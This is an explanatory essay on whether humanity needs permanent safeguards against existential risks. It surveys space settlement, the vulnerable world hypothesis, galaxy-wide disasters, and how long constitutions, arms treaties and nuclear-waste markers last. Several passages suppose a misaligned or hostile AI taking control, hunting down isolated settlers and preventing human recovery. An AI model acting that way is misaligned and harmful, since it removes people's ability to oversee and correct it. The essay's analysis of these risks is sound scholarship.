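Critics replied that humans can rebuild after a disaster, and that governments agreed to ban CFCs when the solution was fairly cheap. Preparing for a danger may also produce technologies that repay the cost. Some compared the monster case to a game of chicken, in which each country would rather someone else paid but all lose if nobody does. Others pointed out that tribes and nations had learned to restrain selfish members because groups that failed to do so died out. The comparison is weaker for humanity as a whole, which has no rival civilisations to learn from. It is also far harder to trace a released pathogen than to identify a cheat in a tribe.

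The strength of the objection depends on how much caution slows growth. If it slowed a country's growth by a hundredth of a percentage point a year, the economy would be about 2% smaller than its rival's after 200 years, which is hardly enough to decide a contest. If it slowed growth by a full percentage point, the economy would be about a seventh of the rival's size. The objection is therefore weak for cheap precautions and strong for expensive ones, including the enormous safety spending that the wealth models eventually require. Its originator concludes that survival would take worldwide coordination that lasts indefinitely despite strong incentives to defect. That would support the claim that humanity needs lasting protection but cast doubt on whether it can build any.

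### Settling other worlds

Space settlement appears to avoid this difficulty, because it would protect humanity without requiring everyone to cooperate. Sagan held that every surviving civilisation is "obliged to become spacefaring", and the astronomer Milan Ćirković defends settlement as the only workable route to long-term survival. The argument is strongest when the settlements fail independently. If each of *k* settlements has a chance *p* of dying out in a century, the chance that all of them do is *p*ᵏ. For ten settlements with a 20% risk each, that is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. An eleventh would bring it below 1 in 14 million.

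This requires the survivors to resettle each lost world before the next century begins. Without resettlement, the ten settlements would last less than fourteen centuries on average, compared with five for a single settlement.

The calculation also fails if one cause can destroy every settlement. Let *s* be the chance of such a shared disaster in a century, and let *p* now cover only the separate dangers. The combined risk is then

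*s* + (1 − *s*)*p*ᵏ

which can never fall below *s*, however many settlements there are. In the table below, every settlement faces a total risk of 20% per century, and the columns differ only in how much of that risk comes from a shared cause:

| Settlements | No shared risk | Shared risk of 0.2% | Shared risk of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.23% | 2.0% |
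| 10 | 1 in 10 million | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 1 in 95 trillion | 0.2% | 2.0% |

If the risk shared by all settlements is 0.2% per century, a hundredth of the risk to each one, the chance of lasting a million years is about 1 in 500 million.

Thorstad argues that the dangers people worry about most could threaten several planets at once. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession, but they make up little of the total risk. On Ord's estimates, removing all the risk from natural causes, climate change and nuclear war would lower the total of one in six by only about a fifth of a percentage point. Most of the rest comes from engineered pandemics and hostile AI. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a machine that controlled all life on Earth would be unable to deal with a few colonists on Mars, or that people who released a lethal pathogen on Earth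 could not get it to other planets.

Settlements around other stars would be safer. Ćirković notes that if nothing can travel faster than light, a civilisation spread over many light years might have years to prepare for a disaster approaching from another system. Thorstad replies that such settlement is many millennia away, too late to end a short time of perils. At a 20% risk per century, humanity would have only about a 1 in 87 chance of surviving the next two thousand years.

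### Could some settlements hide?

Matthew Rendall, who also wrote *Extinction risk and longtermism*, disputes Thorstad's conclusion in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024). He accepts that information, including a hostile AI or a destructive ideology, could travel between worlds at the speed of light, but argues that a transmission can do harm only if somebody receives it. Some groups would leave Earth to escape its civilisation for religious or moral reasons, and others to preserve humanity. Many of them would cut off contact, perhaps using their own AI systems to enforce the isolation. Rendall concedes that some transmissions would still get through, since even twentieth-century totalitarian states could not stop everyone from listening to foreign radio. But he argues that a long future needs only a minority of settlements to survive.

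The arithmetic supports him if there are enough settlements. If each has a 10% chance of escaping a disaster that would otherwise kill everyone, the chance that none escapes is 35% with ten settlements, but about 1 in 38,000 with a hundred. If the risk of such a disaster is 0.2% per century, a hundred settlements would reduce the risk of extinction to about 1 in 19 million per century, provided that the escapes are independent and people replace the lost settlements. The escapes would not be independent if a machine searched for survivors, because whatever enabled it to find one hidden settlement would help it find the others.

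One of Rendall's readers pointed out that an automated killer probe is easier to send across space than a human colony, and that a present-day spacecraft takes only about ten years to reach Pluto. Rendall thought that few attackers would have any reason to hunt down isolated settlers in the outer solar system. The reader answered that an AI that wanted every available resource would have a reason, and that a hostile AI without one might also ignore isolated islanders on Earth. In that case, settling space would add little protection.

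Another reader objected that people living away from Earth would need technology at least as advanced as today's to stay alive. On a world without breathable air, losing the machinery would kill everyone. This weakens Rendall's suggestion that some settlements might survive after renouncing modern technology or falling back to Neolithic conditions.

A defender of settlement replied that a colony could add security without being fully independent. It would only have to outlast a nuclear winter or a pandemic and then send people back to Earth. That is plausible, but it applies only to disasters that leave Earth habitable and the colony untouched.

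### Dangers that grow with the number of settlements

Settlement might also create new dangers. The political theorist Daniel Deudney and the philosopher Émile Torres warn that it could lead to wars between worlds. Deudney compares a settled solar system to the islands of Polynesia with hydrogen bombs. According to *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), Torres uses theories of international relations to argue that the risk of catastrophic conflict in space warrants extreme caution, and says of colonisation that "the longer the delay, the better". No common government could keep the peace among settlements so far apart.

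Rendall replies that distance makes war difficult and probably pointless. Bolivia and Bhutan do not fight each other, presumably because they have so little contact, and an attack that takes years to arrive gives the target time to prepare. Deudney accepts that energy weapons could strike almost instantly across the inner solar system but not over the distances beyond it. Distance would therefore protect settlements around different stars better than colonies within the solar system, which would come first.

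Ćirković answered Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019). He calls Torres's picture of universal conflict largely flawed and fears that people will take it seriously enough to delay or prevent settlement. He also argues that objections to a diversity of civilisations in space come dangerously close to objections to diversity as such, and so could encourage totalitarian ideas. This is a fair warning about where preventing settlement might lead, but it does not show that the settlements would be at peace with one another.

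Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, makes a different objection, which does not depend on war. Some disasters might spread through an entire galaxy. Jordan Stone's examples include self-replicating machines that seek out and destroy life, and vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state that would destroy everything in a bubble growing at the speed of light. Any one star system could start such a disaster, so each new settlement adds to the danger. If *M* settlements each have a chance *a* of starting one in a century, the combined risk is

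1 − (1 − *a*)ᴹ

Adding settlements protects humanity from disasters that can kill only one settlement, because all of them would have to fail before humanity died out. But it also raises the chance that one of them starts a disaster that kills everyone. Suppose each settlement faces, per century, a 20% risk of its own destruction and a one in a billion chance of starting a disaster that ends them all. The risk of extinction would be lowest with thirteen settlements, at about 1 in 72 million. It would be 0.1% with a million settlements and about 9.5% with a hundred million.

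Stone therefore regards a galaxy-wide catastrophe as effectively certain in the long run, if such disasters are possible. His evidence that they are possible consists of his own guesses about ten kinds of danger. For example, he puts the chance that vacuum decay is possible at 50%, and the chance that self-replicating machines could end a galactic civilisation at 75%. If the ten were independent, his figures would imply a 99.6% chance that at least one is real and capable of such destruction. That result depends heavily on the high probabilities he gives to the machines and superintelligent AI. One reply to Stone argues that most of the dangers on his list either rest on doubtful physics or, like the machines, can be defended against.

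Another reply is that probes flying apart at close to the speed of light would put some of humanity permanently out of reach of any disaster. Speed alone would not achieve this, since a bubble expanding at the speed of light eventually overtakes anything slower. But the expansion of the universe is accelerating, so sufficiently distant regions will lose all contact with one another. By this account, our own group of galaxies will be isolated in 100 to 150 billion years. Reaching more distant galaxies early enough could provide protection, but humanity would first have to survive a very long period in which one disaster could still reach every settlement.

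Stone's remedy is a government that spreads ahead of the settlers or with them, knows every route to such a disaster, observes everything relevant and has the power to intervene. It must also be impossible to overthrow or evade. He admits that this would be something like a god, probably a superintelligent AI, and that it sounds very authoritarian. He would ban interstellar travel until people had solved the problem. The median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, put the first interstellar mission in 2248, so the ban would have to start within about two centuries.

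On this view, spreading through space makes a permanent safeguard more necessary. A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* expected superintelligent AI to be governing humanity before any interstellar civilisation existed, so the problem would not arise. Stone also expected AI governance to come first, but he feared that a first mission might leave even earlier and that its passengers or their descendants might refuse to be governed. In *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, he returned to the question of solutions, which he thought his first essay had left too open.

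### Running out of dangerous inventions

Ord suggests in *The Precipice* that there may be only a limited number of new dangers for people to create, and that humanity might reach a technological ceiling. Writers on the subject use the term technological maturity for the point at which a civilisation has developed nearly every important technology that the laws of nature allow. If most of the danger lies in trying something for the first time, the risk would stop accumulating after the last invention.

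Thorstad gives a reason to expect the risk to rise before it falls. Pessimists think the risk is high now because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will probably be far more powerful. This is compatible with the argument from a ceiling, in which the risk falls only after the last dangerous invention. But nobody knows how many of these inventions remain or how long they will take, so the dangerous period could be too long to survive.

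Even if there were nothing left to invent, people could still misuse existing inventions. Once someone learns to make a lethal pathogen, the knowledge stays available in every later century. Suppose a thousand groups can make one, and each has a one in a million chance per century of releasing it and killing everyone. The combined risk is about 0.1% per century. To bring the total down to 1 in 14 million, each group's chance would have to fall to 1 in 14 billion. Stone's galaxy-wide disasters would also remain a danger after the science is finished, and the risk grows with the number of people able to cause one.

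Whether misuse remains dangerous depends on whether mature technology helps attackers or defenders more. Stone expects attackers to win once technology matures, noting that nuclear weapons could destroy within an hour a country that took thousands of years to build. Rendall answers that most scholars of war who find it useful to compare attack and defence think defenders tend to have the advantage. Their evidence comes from armies fighting over territory, where an attacker usually wants to keep what it conquers, so it applies much less to someone willing to destroy everything, including themselves. Cheap, universal protection might give defenders the advantage against pathogens. If vacuum decay is possible, a defence against it seems unlikely, and people could only prevent anyone from starting it.

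Dangers of that kind would still call for lasting safeguards after invention ended, but a fixed rule would then be more attractive. The objection that its drafters cannot foresee new dangers would no longer apply, because a civilisation that had discovered everything could list them all.

Its people would still have to know that they had reached that point. Stone tried a rough test by counting 100 threats from space by the decade in which scientists discovered them, and found signs that the rate of discovery had passed its peak. He did not trust the pattern, and assumed that his list of galaxy-wide dangers contained less than half of the real ones. Such a slowdown has misled scientists before. In 1894, two years before Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity, the physicist Albert Michelson thought it probable that most of the great underlying principles of physics had been firmly established.

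## Which dangers would call for a prohibition that never lapses?

The case for a rule that nobody can repeal is strongest against a danger that people know how to create, cannot defend against and could not survive even once. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best-known account of how an invention might pose such a danger.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. The balls so far have been mostly white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that, invariably or by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. If the urn contains a black ball and research continues, somebody will eventually draw it, and the technology cannot then be uninvented.

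In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, a piece of metal and some glass would have been enough. In that world, Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because he would have had to tell other physicists why they should stop publishing. If the US government had shut the physics departments, students would have tried to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery themselves. Even if civilisation had collapsed, later people would have rediscovered the method once they studied nuclear physics.

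Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and there is no reliable way to solve global problems where vital national interests are at stake. Human motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

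Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. Killing 15% of people today would mean more than a billion deaths, but humanity could recover, so this is a much lower bar than existential catastrophe. He chose it to identify when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic countermeasures. He leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody has good grounds for being confident that it is false.

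He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from household materials | Policing that stops every attempt |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, gain by using a destructive capability | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate | Strong global governance |
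| 2b | A great many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance and ordinary law enforcement |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden flaw that careful people overlook | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into another form of matter | More caution, if everyone else is cautious too |

### Why Bostrom thinks milder measures would fail

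Halting all invention would be permanent stagnation, which Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe in itself. He favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. This gains time, but it cannot solve the problem if destruction still has the advantage over protection after every technology has matured. Censorship fails because other people rediscover the secret, and deterrence does not work on anyone willing to die.

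Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who want destruction, would cut the risk from Type-1 technologies by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one such person or many thousands, so he spreads his uncertainty evenly over several powers of ten. Halving the number of people moves it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, which lowers the risk by about a tenth if the uncertainty covers three powers of ten and by about a twentieth if it covers six.

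The remaining option is policing. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If 8,000 people each made one attempt, the police could miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000 if they were to have a 99% chance of stopping them all. In the system Bostrom sketches, everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, and software would alert officers to suspicious behaviour. He acknowledges that a tyranny could use the same system. Global governance would also have to compel reluctant states to take part, because if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, one unpoliced country would endanger all the others.

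Bostrom argues that states would have to build these capabilities in advance. Misuse might follow a discovery within days or hours, whereas a surveillance system takes years to build and treaties can take decades. He suggests that a state could keep such a system on standby. If he is right, a later generation that dismantled the system might not be able to rebuild it in time when the danger returned.

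Bostrom says that a general ability to handle Type-1 inventions would require real-time worldwide surveillance, though he adds that he has not weighed all the arguments against it. A commenter on the online essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* reads him as calling for mass surveillance only in the case of a pathogen that could kill billions after one malicious use. The recommendation is conditional, as the commenter says, but the condition is broader than that.

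### When one lapse is too many

Bostrom's argument calls for strong protection, but it does not follow that the protection must never lapse. Whether a lapse would be tolerable depends on four features of the danger:

- **One failure is enough.** If a single release or accident can cause the whole catastrophe, people cannot learn from a smaller one and tighten the rules.
- **Nobody can unlearn the knowledge.** Otherwise a lapse would do no harm until somebody made the discovery again.
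- **A few people can cause the harm.** A danger that takes thousands of workers and a large industry is much easier to notice and stop in time.
- **There is no recovery.** If survivors could rebuild, they could also restore the law.

Together, these features raise the chance that a lapse ends in catastrophe. They matter because any law that people can repeal will probably lapse at some point. If the chance of repeal is 1% per century, or roughly one in 400 per generation, the chance of at least one repeal within 10,000 years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

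A stricter amendment procedure would postpone the problem. If it cut the chance of repeal to 0.01% per century, the chance within 10,000 years would fall to 1%, but over a million years it would be 63% again. The risk is higher if the prohibition depends on every country keeping its own law. If each of 193 countries independently has a 1% chance of repeal per century, the chance that at least one repeals within a century is 86%.

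The assumption of a constant 1% could be wrong in either direction. Old laws may gain a standing that makes repeal less likely. But a prohibition that works also prevents the disasters that would remind people why they wanted it. Bostrom expects strong public support for drastic measures after a few cities are destroyed, and doubts the political will would ever appear without such a warning. A society that has gone five thousand years without a disaster may find the restrictions hard to justify.

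How much a repeal matters depends on how likely a catastrophe is before the prohibition is restored. If a prohibition had a 1% chance of lapsing each century, and each lapse lasted a century and carried a 20% risk of catastrophe, lapses would add about an 18% risk over 10,000 years. If each lapse carried a risk of only 0.1%, they would add about 0.1%, and ordinary law would be enough. If every lapse were fatal, the added risk would be 63%, the full chance of at least one lapse in that time. Restoring the prohibition recovers much of its value in milder cases but would come too late in this one, so the case for entrenchment is strongest here.

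A permanent prohibition might also win wide support. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) observe in *AGI and Lock-in* that many groups would agree that some catastrophes must not happen "even once", such as the use of weapons powerful enough to make civilisation collapse. People who disagree about religion or economics could still share this aim, but they might disagree about which rule would achieve it or who should enforce it. *AGI and Lock-in* treats the difficulty of reaching agreement as a larger obstacle to stable arrangements than their cost.

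### Testing the candidates

Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and misaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with humanity's) meet the four conditions to different degrees:

| Danger | One failure is enough | Knowledge is permanent | A few people can cause it | No recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arsenals | Only if it leads to full-scale war | Yes | No, building them takes a state | Unlikely |
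| Engineered pathogens | Only if far worse than past pandemics | Yes | Possibly, and more easily over time | Possible in the worst case |
| Misaligned AI | Possibly | Yes | Not at first | Yes, if it takes control |

Nuclear arsenals do not call for a prohibition that never lapses. Humanity survived the atomic bombing of two cities in 1945 and later negotiated limits on the weapons. Only nine states have them, and inspectors can look for the industry that produces the fissile material. A country that left a disarmament treaty would usually need time to build an arsenal, so other countries would have some chance to respond. But a few people can be enough to use an existing arsenal. According to Bostrom, the leaders of the August 1991 coup at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

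Nuclear war is still intolerable even though it fails the test. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security*, regards it as an objective existential threat that puts humanity in a state of emergency, and holds that the liberal international order has not dealt with it. If a nuclear war could permanently end humanity's prospects, the arsenals would meet the condition of no recovery. Even then, because it takes a state to build the weapons, governments could still use inspections and treaties that they revise as the weapons change.

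Engineered pathogens come closer to meeting the conditions for a permanent prohibition. Bostrom imagines an agent that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that would kill billions after one release. He thinks civilisation in such a world would probably last no more than a few years unless it had left the semi-anarchic condition. Nobody has shown that such an agent is possible, and the tournament's superforecasters thought extinction from engineered pathogens very unlikely. But if one exists, it meets every condition except perhaps the last.

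Whether a prohibition should be permanent or temporary depends on whether defences can catch up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that attackers have the advantage, because a cure takes a long time to develop while the pathogen copies itself, and because an attacker needs to find only one weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it, but the report treats how to influence that balance as an open question. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) adds that the balance may matter most when a field nears its performance ceiling, because defenders can then no longer rely on having better tools than attackers.

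In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability opens when people discover the dangerous method and closes when protection becomes good enough at a reasonable cost. It stays open for good only if no protective technology is possible and people never lose the ability to cause the harm. Nuclear weapons may be an example, since the American missile defence programme of the Cold War never produced the impermeable shield its planners wanted. The vulnerability to pathogens may not be permanent, because whether a molecule causes a pandemic depends partly on which antibodies people's immune systems can make, and medicine can change that (Nielsen 2023, *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*).

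A takeover by misaligned AI would meet two of the conditions, because one failure would be enough and the system could prevent people from recovering. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that humanity could permanently lose power if it kept building more capable AI systems, in larger numbers, without much progress on aligning them. In the early stages, though, only a few powerful developers could cause this. Bostrom describes their problem as a Type-2a vulnerability, in which competition forces the leader either to launch before its system is safe or to lose its lead to someone who takes more risks.

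A permanent ban would fit this danger only if nobody could ever solve the technical problem. Finnveden and his co-authors suspect that people could find an adequate solution given enough time and effort, though they do not predict that anyone will. If they are right, a suitable prohibition would last only until developers could show that their systems were safe. Someone might still build an unsafe system after that, so a body would have to keep checking systems against a safety standard that improves with knowledge.

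Hypothetical physics disasters, such as vacuum decay, fit the test best on three counts, because no defence or recovery is conceivable and one event would end everything. They also have the weakest evidence. Physicists have concluded that particle accelerators have a completely negligible chance of setting one off. Bostrom replies that calculations can contain hidden errors. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly ignored the contribution of one form of lithium.

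He also considers a version of 1945 in which careful study had left a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and another ten years of work would have settled the question. He supposes that the scientists would have thought it highly desirable for humanity to wait the ten years, and adds in a note, "And if 10 years, why not permanently." This reason for a ban would disappear if the work showed that ignition was impossible, but the ban could never safely end if the work showed that ignition was certain.

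### Is the hypothesis right?

The essay *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects to Bostrom's hypothesis that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that we need not assume technological development will continue. The first objection is true but only somewhat reassuring if a few people could cause one. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them. The second objection doesn't refute the hypothesis, which is only about what would happen if development continued. Stopping development would be another way to avoid the danger, but it would mean giving up the benefits of new technology.

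Nielsen sets out a rival view, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even without better policing or governance. He regards the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum and does not claim to know where the truth lies. He illustrates how hard it would be to find out with an imagined planet that has an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, but once their chemists understood combustion, anyone could start one that burned across the planet.

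The example also raises a problem for entrenchment that Nielsen does not spell out. The inhabitants could not have banned fire before they discovered it, and afterwards everyone would have learned how to destroy the world from any law that named the forbidden act. Whoever drafted a permanent prohibition would face Szilard's dilemma, and so would every generation that had to explain the rule to its children.

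In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects to the image of inventors drawing blindly from an urn. Each new technology builds on others, so researchers could map the possible technologies in advance and mark the dangerous ones. A good map would let people forbid a few lines of research without restricting everyone else. To show that such a map is feasible, Ćirković cites experts who wrongly declared things impossible, such as Orville Wright, who thought no aeroplane would ever fly from New York to Paris. But these cases are a reason to doubt the map, since its makers would have to judge correctly what is possible. Bostrom also notes that assessing a risk can itself spread dangerous information.

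Ćirković's other point is that the apocalyptic residual can grow. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is poor evidence of how often repression radicalises people, but if repression does so, a repressive safeguard could make its own lapse more dangerous. Suppose policing stops 99% of attempts but triples the number of people who would make one. Successful attempts still fall to 3% of their former number. If the policing then lapses, there are three times as many successful attempts as if it had never existed.

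*Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) criticises the vulnerable world hypothesis as the most dramatic sign that embracing security thinking uncritically may lead to surveillance of the whole planet. The paper distinguishes a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which concerns the conditions that might make harm possible later. Emergency powers against an invading army can end when the army leaves, but powers against technologies that might destroy civilisation have no such end, because another might always remain to be discovered. The danger may still be real, but somebody would have to decide which possibilities justify permanent powers, and Hobson and Corry fear that a global security elite would decide in its own interests.

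Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that civilisation could collapse without any black ball. Ordinary, useful inventions come to depend on one another, and designers favour efficiency over spare capacity. If a system needs all of its parts and part *i* has a chance *F*ᵢ of failing, the chance that the system fails is

1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)(1 − *F*₃)…

If a system has 100 parts that each have an independent 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 9.5%. With 500 parts, it is 39%. A farm once needed little more than a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, but a modern farm depends on satellites, chip factories and remote servers. Manheim lists several developments that would refute his hypothesis, such as new technologies that favour robustness, or enough wealth to pay for backups everywhere. If he is right, there is no single technology to prohibit,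 and people would have to keep finding and strengthening weak points as the system changed.

### Which dangers need only a lasting function?

Fragility of this kind needs continuous maintenance, which no list of forbidden acts could provide. Type-2b dangers don't need a fixed rule either, because the damage builds up slowly. In Bostrom's example of extreme warming, governments could hold polluters responsible afterwards and tolerate a few who escaped. Nuclear arsenals need continued inspection as weapons and rivalries change, and misaligned AI needs a standard that can become stricter or more precise.

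Protection against pathogens may have to continue without a break for as long as attackers have the advantage, but its rules would still have to change. Bostrom recommends partial measures such as screening laboratory staff, monitoring outbreaks and having a few closely watched companies supply synthetic DNA. As an example of how such rules become outdated, he cites the controls on people who handle dangerous microbes, which became more important in the United States and elsewhere after the anthrax attacks of 2001. These controls still concentrate on access to physical samples, although the main concern is increasingly information and technology. An unamendable law from that period would have made that focus permanent.

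## How long have safeguards and institutions lasted so far?

National constitutions are the best-documented example of rules meant to last. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, traced the constitutional history of every independent state from 1789 to 2006, except the United Kingdom, which has no single written constitution. They counted 792 constitutional systems. By 2006, governments had replaced 518 and suspended 82, leaving 192 in force.

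The researchers counted a change as an amendment if the government followed the constitution's own procedure for changing it, and as a replacement if it did not. They then applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients will live. This method can include the 192 constitutions still in force, even though nobody knows how long they will last.

The average constitution lasted 17 years. About 7% lasted less than two years, and only 19% reached fifty years. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, the 2009 book that grew out of this work, puts the median lifespan at 19 years. The average was 32 years in Western Europe and about 10 in Africa. The overall average was 21 years up to the First World War and 12 afterwards, and this decline remained after the researchers allowed for wars, coups and other differences between periods.

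### What helped constitutions to survive

Elkins and colleagues trace most constitutional replacements to a leader who finds the constitution's limits inconvenient. The leader can obey the limits, amend the text, get a favourable interpretation from the courts, or discard the document. Brazil's constitution would have barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937 and issued another. Defeat in war, coups, moves towards dictatorship and new constitutions in neighbouring countries also raised the risk of replacement.

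Constitutions lasted longer if a court had the power to interpret them. Ratification by the public or an elected convention also helped, but only in democracies. Ease of amendment had a large effect too. Political turmoil produces both amendments and replacements, so the researchers could not measure ease by counting amendments. They instead estimated how much each procedural rule, such as the size of the majority required, changed the frequency of amendment when other conditions were equal. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend.

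This finding covers whole constitutions, and a constitution can survive while a rule inside it disappears. Presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia had their constitutions amended in the 1990s and 2000s so that they could run again. If a constitution banned research on some pathogen and a later government removed the ban by amendment, the constitution would still count as surviving in the data, although the safeguard had lapsed. Rules can also outlast the government or document that created them. Chile's 1980 constitution, written under the dictator Augusto Pinochet, outlasted his regime, and a country that replaces its constitution usually keeps many of the old provisions.

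The United States is an exception, since its constitution has lasted more than two centuries despite being very hard to amend. Judges have adapted it by reinterpreting the text, which may have partly substituted for formal amendment. Norway's constitution of 1814 fits the general pattern better. Ginsburg and Melton credit its long life chiefly to the ease of changing it, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014).

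### Arms-control treaties

Treaties that limit weapons are closer to the safeguards in this debate. New START, which capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, took effect in 2011 for ten years. The two governments extended it for five more years in 2021, according to The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026), and it expired on 5 February 2026. It had partly stopped working in February 2023, when Russia suspended its participation, ending a system of inspections and notifications. Over the treaty's life, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notices about the movement of weapons, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026).

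Treaties with no expiry date can also end when a party withdraws. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in force from 1988, had no end date, but each let a party leave on six months' notice. Both ended after the United States withdrew, the first in 2002 and the second in 2019. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines.

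New START also shows how a rule can become outdated. It limited only the United States and Russia because they held nearly all the warheads. China now has an estimated 600, and the Pentagon expects it to have 1,000 by 2030. President Trump wanted any new treaty to include China, which refuses to join until the other two make deep cuts. In February 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen that November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no deadline and did not commit to a new treaty (Gulf News, *'No winners in nuclear war'*). Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with their declaration (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

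Limits on these arsenals lasted longer than any one agreement. Salon's *We're at risk of an arms race* (2026) reports that Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, said the two countries were without a treaty on strategic forces for the first time since 1972. By his account, successive treaties limited the arsenals for 54 years.

### Judging by survivors

Some institutions are far older. The Catholic Church has existed for nearly two thousand years, and the University of Bologna traces its origin to 1088. These examples are weak evidence that a well-made institution can be expected to last for millennia, because the comparison leaves out the institutions that failed. Suppose people established 10,000 institutions, each with a 50% chance of ending in any century. After a thousand years about ten would remain. They would look sturdy, but each would still have only a 50% chance of lasting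 another century.

Ginsburg and Melton count only 14 constitutions that reached a hundred years, out of some 900 ever enacted. This fraction understates a constitution's chance of lasting that long, because most of the 900 were enacted less than a century ago.

### Planning for ten thousand years

Nuclear waste disposal is the clearest case of people planning thousands of years ahead. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) holds waste from the American nuclear weapons programme in salt beds in south-eastern New Mexico. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires a reasonable expectation that, if nobody disturbs the site, no member of the public will receive more than 15 millirem of radiation a year from it for 10,000 years. That is roughly a twentieth of what an average American receives from natural sources. The agency later set limits covering a million years for the proposed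 repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

The same regulations allow very little reliance on institutions. Operators should maintain guards, fences and other active controls for as long as practicable, but their safety calculations may not count on these for more than 100 years after disposal, under a rule quoted by the New Mexico Environment Department (2023). The calculations may give credit for markers and archives for several hundred years at most, so for most of the 10,000 years the rock has to contain the waste without help from institutions. Even while markers and archives do receive credit, the calculations may not assume that they will prevent every intrusion, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Title 40 CFR Part 191*.

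Geologists can study the salt at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), and they know it has been there for about 250 million years. No experiment, observation or model could settle what societies might live near the site in the future, so four teams of experts imagined them, as *Expert judgement on inadvertent human intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Trauth, 1991) describes. The main worry was that people would forget the waste was there and drill into it while looking for oil or gas.

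The Department of Energy, which runs WIPP, therefore also planned markers. The design included an earth bank, granite monuments, an information centre, buried rooms and small buried markers, with records kept in archives elsewhere. An expert panel had advised using several languages, pictures and scientific diagrams, and building with materials of little value to thieves, according to *Expert judgment on markers to deter inadvertent human intrusion*.

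Trauth, Guzowski and colleagues (1996), in *Effectiveness of Passive Institutional Controls in Reducing Inadvertent Human Intrusion*, argued that this system would fail no more than 1% of the time between 100 and 700 years after disposal. They cited Stonehenge, the Egyptian pyramids and the stone that carries the Code of Hammurabi as evidence of durability. They also searched drilling records and found only five wells in the wrong place out of more than 400,000. But all the monuments they cited are ones that survived, and the drilling records show how rarely companies make mistakes while the present maps, leases and records are in use. Neither is strong evidence about a society that has lost those documents. The EPA refused the credit on the narrower ground that the department had not used a formal procedure for eliciting expert judgement.

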